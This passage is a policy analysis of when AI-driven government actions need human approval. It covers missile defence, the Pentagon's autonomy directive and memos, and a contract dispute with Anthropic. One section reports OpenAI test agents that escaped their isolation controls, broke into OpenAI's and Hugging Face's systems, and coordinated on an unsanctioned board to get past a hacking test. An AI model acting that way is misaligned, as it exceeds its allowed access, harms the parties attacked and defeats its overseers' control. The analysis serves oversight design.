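The second AI approver would therefore stop fewer than one in five of the bad actions that the first one approved. An attacker who could deceive one model might well deceive the other too.

Even an AI check this weak could be worth adding if it takes only seconds and wrongly stops few good actions. Using it to replace one of two human approvers is harder to justify if another AI system prepared the request, because the remaining official may be the only person who has looked at the original evidence.

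## Where would approval delays matter most for governments that use AI?

An official who reads the original evidence before approving an action needs at least a few minutes. The crew of a missile battery may not have that long, while a family waiting weeks for a benefit decision would hardly notice the delay. The table compares four kinds of government work in which AI could take over most of the steps other than approval.

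| Use | Time available | Can officials undo a mistake? | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network defence | Under a minute to about half an hour after a prompt alarm | Usually, if they only disconnected something | Interrupt a service people depend on |
| Missile defence and other weapons | Seconds to half an hour for an interception, often days for a planned strike | No | Bring down an airliner or kill civilians |
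| Public warnings | Minutes to hours | Partly, by sending a correction | Cause panic, or teach people to ignore alerts |
| Spending and benefits | Usually days to months | Sometimes | Pay a fraudulent supplier, or leave a family without money |

In missile defence, waiting for human approval would be decisive. Suppose a crew has one minute to fire and each official takes five minutes on average to answer, with the exponential response times assumed earlier. A single official would answer in time in 18% of attacks, and at least two out of three officials would in 9%. Both officials out of two would answer in time in only 3%, so requiring both to approve would prevent nearly every interception.

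In network defence, approval delays are decisive only after someone has noticed the intruder, and Ireland's health service noticed too late. Once AI detects intruders promptly, approval becomes the slowest step in the response.

The delay in issuing a public warning depends on who has to approve it. Approval from a second officer in the same room adds about a minute, which matters little if the floodwater takes an hour to arrive. In Valencia, officials held back a finished warning for 146 minutes, and it came too late for some towns.

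Getting a spending decision signed usually takes little time compared with finding a supplier or rebuilding a road. FEMA's call centres after the Texas floods were an exception, because their funding lapsed in the week survivors needed to call. Benefit decisions can also take a long time if thousands of them must go through the same few caseworkers.

### Approving each action or approving the system

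Officials can approve each action as it comes up, or they can approve a system once, set limits on what it may do, and let it act within them. With the second method, called pre-delegation to software, the wait happens before the emergency, so approval adds no delay during one. But the approvers have to judge actions before they know what those actions will be, and if they set a limit badly, the system may repeat the same mistake every time it acts.

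The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon at each of two stages, unless an exemption applies. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

| Stage | Officials who must all approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
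| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

In the first review, reviewers check the design, including whether the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask the operator if it cannot. In the second, they check the results of realistic tests, the legal review, operator training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require both reviews again.

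In cases of urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive sets no deadline for the reviews or for the waiver.

Some defensive weapons don't need the senior reviews. The exemption covers systems that protect staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. These systems may target only objects, and an operator must be able to stop them. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, explains that such systems have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. The department has thus removed the extra approvals where time is shortest.

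The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so software that attacks another country's network without an operator doesn't need these three officials' approval. Other rules on offensive operations still apply.

Nobody outside the department knows how long the senior reviews take. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. After the 2023 revision, the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop (2023). No public evidence therefore shows that the reviews have delayed a weapon or stopped a bad one.

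### Fewer approvals in 2026

In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by law. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where he wanted "blockers" removed. He also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The reviews required by Directive 3000.09 are department policy rather than law, so the board might be able to waive them too, although the memo doesn't mention the directive.

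Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", the latter being the risk that an AI system does something its users did not intend. He did not estimate either risk or distinguish between uses. The claim is plausible for systems that intercept drones but much less so for software that processes contracts.

Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones was more specific. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a ten-day target for legal reviews of weapons and temporary approvals for systems that tests show to be of low or manageable risk. If an approver does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. An approver who refuses must sign an explanation, which discourages careless refusals but may push a doubtful official to approve. The memo leaves the rules for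 using these weapons unchanged, so it speeds up the approval of systems but not of individual shots. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but there appears to be no public report of a new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, particularly if it shortened testing.

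A Senate committee took the opposite approach and voted to write the existing reviews into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would put the reviews beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The draft would also require a way for operators to intervene and a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

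Military planners are also preparing for fewer approvals of individual actions. The targeting doctrine they revised in April says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about future war and the official was describing current practice.

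If officials approve a system in advance, someone has to check later that it still behaves as they expected. GAO asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches staff the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, an unmonitored system could keep acting under an approval long after the conditions that justified it had changed.

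### The disputed call to Anthropic

A company that supplies AI could become another approver if its contract restricts what the government may do. Anthropic's Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work in early 2026. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used in autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses".

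Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Michael asked whether, if Claude could help to stop them, the company's ban on autonomous weapons would prevent it from doing so.

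People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In the official account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei ended his answer by saying "we'd work it out". Anthropic called the accusation "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for that purpose.

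Michael's recollections partly support the company. He told the online publication Pirate Wires that Anthropic had granted an exception when he described a swarm of drones attacking a sleeping base. He complained that he then had to imagine every other wartime situation that might need an exception.

The two sides discussed missile defence, and Anthropic was willing to permit it. Amodei told Hegseth so in person on 24 February. Accounts of what he said in the earlier exchange conflict, and no recording or transcript appears to be public. Nobody has reported an actual attack in which American forces had to wait for Anthropic.

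If the administration's version is right, the arrangement would have been dangerous, because a company employee would have had to answer the telephone while missiles were in the air. If Anthropic's version is right, the exception would have given permission in advance, so nobody would have needed to call, and the two sides would have disagreed only about uses that neither had thought of. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." That is a fair objection to a list of individual scenarios, but the contract could have permitted a whole category, such as defence against incoming missiles and drones, much as Directive 3000.09 does. Permission for every lawful use also removes the company's check on uses that leave plenty of time to ask, such as a surveillance programme.

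The two sides did not agree. Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In early March, the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026).

Under Trump's June memorandum, national security agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This prevents a supplier from delaying an action by refusing consent. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault also cannot switch the system off without the government.

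### Seven hundred agents and a late discovery

The Pentagon's disputes concern what happens if a good action comes too late. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted quickly and without approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models, running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

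About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which describes findings by the AI research institute METR. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board as they tried to work out how to get past a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, so the six days may include earlier attempts.

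Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

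METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent evidence. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They were therefore better able to check how the agents worked together than why the company had missed the earlier signs.

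Approving each step would have been impractical. An official who spent one minute reading each of the 70,000 messages and files would have needed 29 forty-hour weeks. The agents were also not asking for permission, and an approver can refuse only what somebody submits or what the software holds for approval. The useful time to check was before the tests, when somebody could have asked whether the isolation worked and whether earlier escapes had been fixed. A second official who only confirmed that the isolation was switched on would have added nothing.

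Does faster action make such a check more valuable? Suppose a share b of new systems are bad and a review catches a share s of those. Each system takes r actions a day. A bad one does harm h with each action until somebody stops it after D days. A good one produces a benefit v with each action, and the review delays its start by d days. Leaving aside the cost of the review and any good systems it rejects, the review is worthwhile if

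b × s × r × h × D > (1 − b) × r × v × d.

The system's speed, r, doesn't affect whether a review is worthwhile, because it is on both sides of the comparison and cancels. A system that acts a hundred times faster does a hundred times as much harm before anyone stops it, but delaying a good one also loses a hundred times as much benefit. The time taken to notice a fault matters more. Suppose one system in ten is bad and a week's review catches 80% of the bad ones. If a fault would take nine days to notice, the review is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about nine times as much harm as a useful one does good. If the fault would take 60 days to notice, the threshold falls to 1.3 times.

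Speed strengthens the case for requiring approval beforehand when it lets a bad action finish before anyone notices, because only a prior check or much faster detection can then prevent the harm. A human intruder who needed three weeks to break into Hugging Face might have been caught on the ninth day. The AI agents had finished by the third day, so discovering them on the ninth could not prevent the break-in.

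### Unaffordable or more necessary?

The case against joint approval is strongest when a government faces an opponent. An attacker can strike while approvers are asleep, or send so many false alarms that approvers can't read all the resulting requests. The average wait understates the problem, because the attacker will try to strike when the wait is longest. A defender who needs approval before each response may lose to an attacker who needs none, even if the approvers almost never refuse.

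The argument for removing approval is convincing for intercepting missiles and for cutting an infected computer off from a network. It doesn't justify removing approval from a strike planned over several days, or from an attack on a foreign server that could disrupt a hospital. It is weak for most public warnings, since no adversary times a flood and officials can agree in advance on the river level that triggers a warning. Earthquakes are an exception because a warning may come only seconds before the shaking. For spending, it applies only to a few urgent purchases, and even mask buyers in 2020 usually had days rather than seconds to decide.

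The case for more joint approval is that AI systems can carry out orders without the informal checks that people provide. When many people carry out a foolish order, any of them may question it, delay or refuse. Copies of one AI system also share its faults, so a single mistake can occur everywhere at once. Formal approvals then have to catch the errors that colleagues used to stop.

Suppose a caseworker decides 20 benefit claims a day and misreads a rule that affects 2% of them. In 30 working days, 12 people receive a wrong decision. An AI system that applied the rule the same way to 5,000 claims a day would give 3,000 people a wrong decision over the same period. Testing a new system for a week to avoid that would be worth the delay, provided caseworkers kept deciding claims in the meantime. Reviewing all 5,000 claims by hand every day, however, would bring back the queue of people waiting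 for decisions.

A mistaken public warning can reach a whole state even if someone prepared it slowly, as in Hawaii. Most statewide alerts therefore justify a minute's delay for a second person on duty to approve them, while a prepared warning to a few riverside streets could go out automatically. In network defence, the same reasoning supports requiring approval before AI shuts down an entire hospital network or enters anyone else's systems.

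In missile defence, nobody will have time to examine each target, so the argument supports having several people approve the weapon and its limits beforehand. It also supports a new review when the software changes. Hegseth wants to deploy new models within 30 days, which could therefore conflict with Directive 3000.09 if those models controlled weapons.

Usually, then, the first argument is about approving each action and the second is about approving the system. They conflict when an action is fast and irreversible and officials cannot define beforehand the conditions for taking it. For example, an aircraft that stops answering its radio and turns towards a city may be under attack or may have an electrical fault. Asking two people for approval could take longer than the rest of the flight, but firing automatically could kill everyone on board an aircraft that was trying to land.
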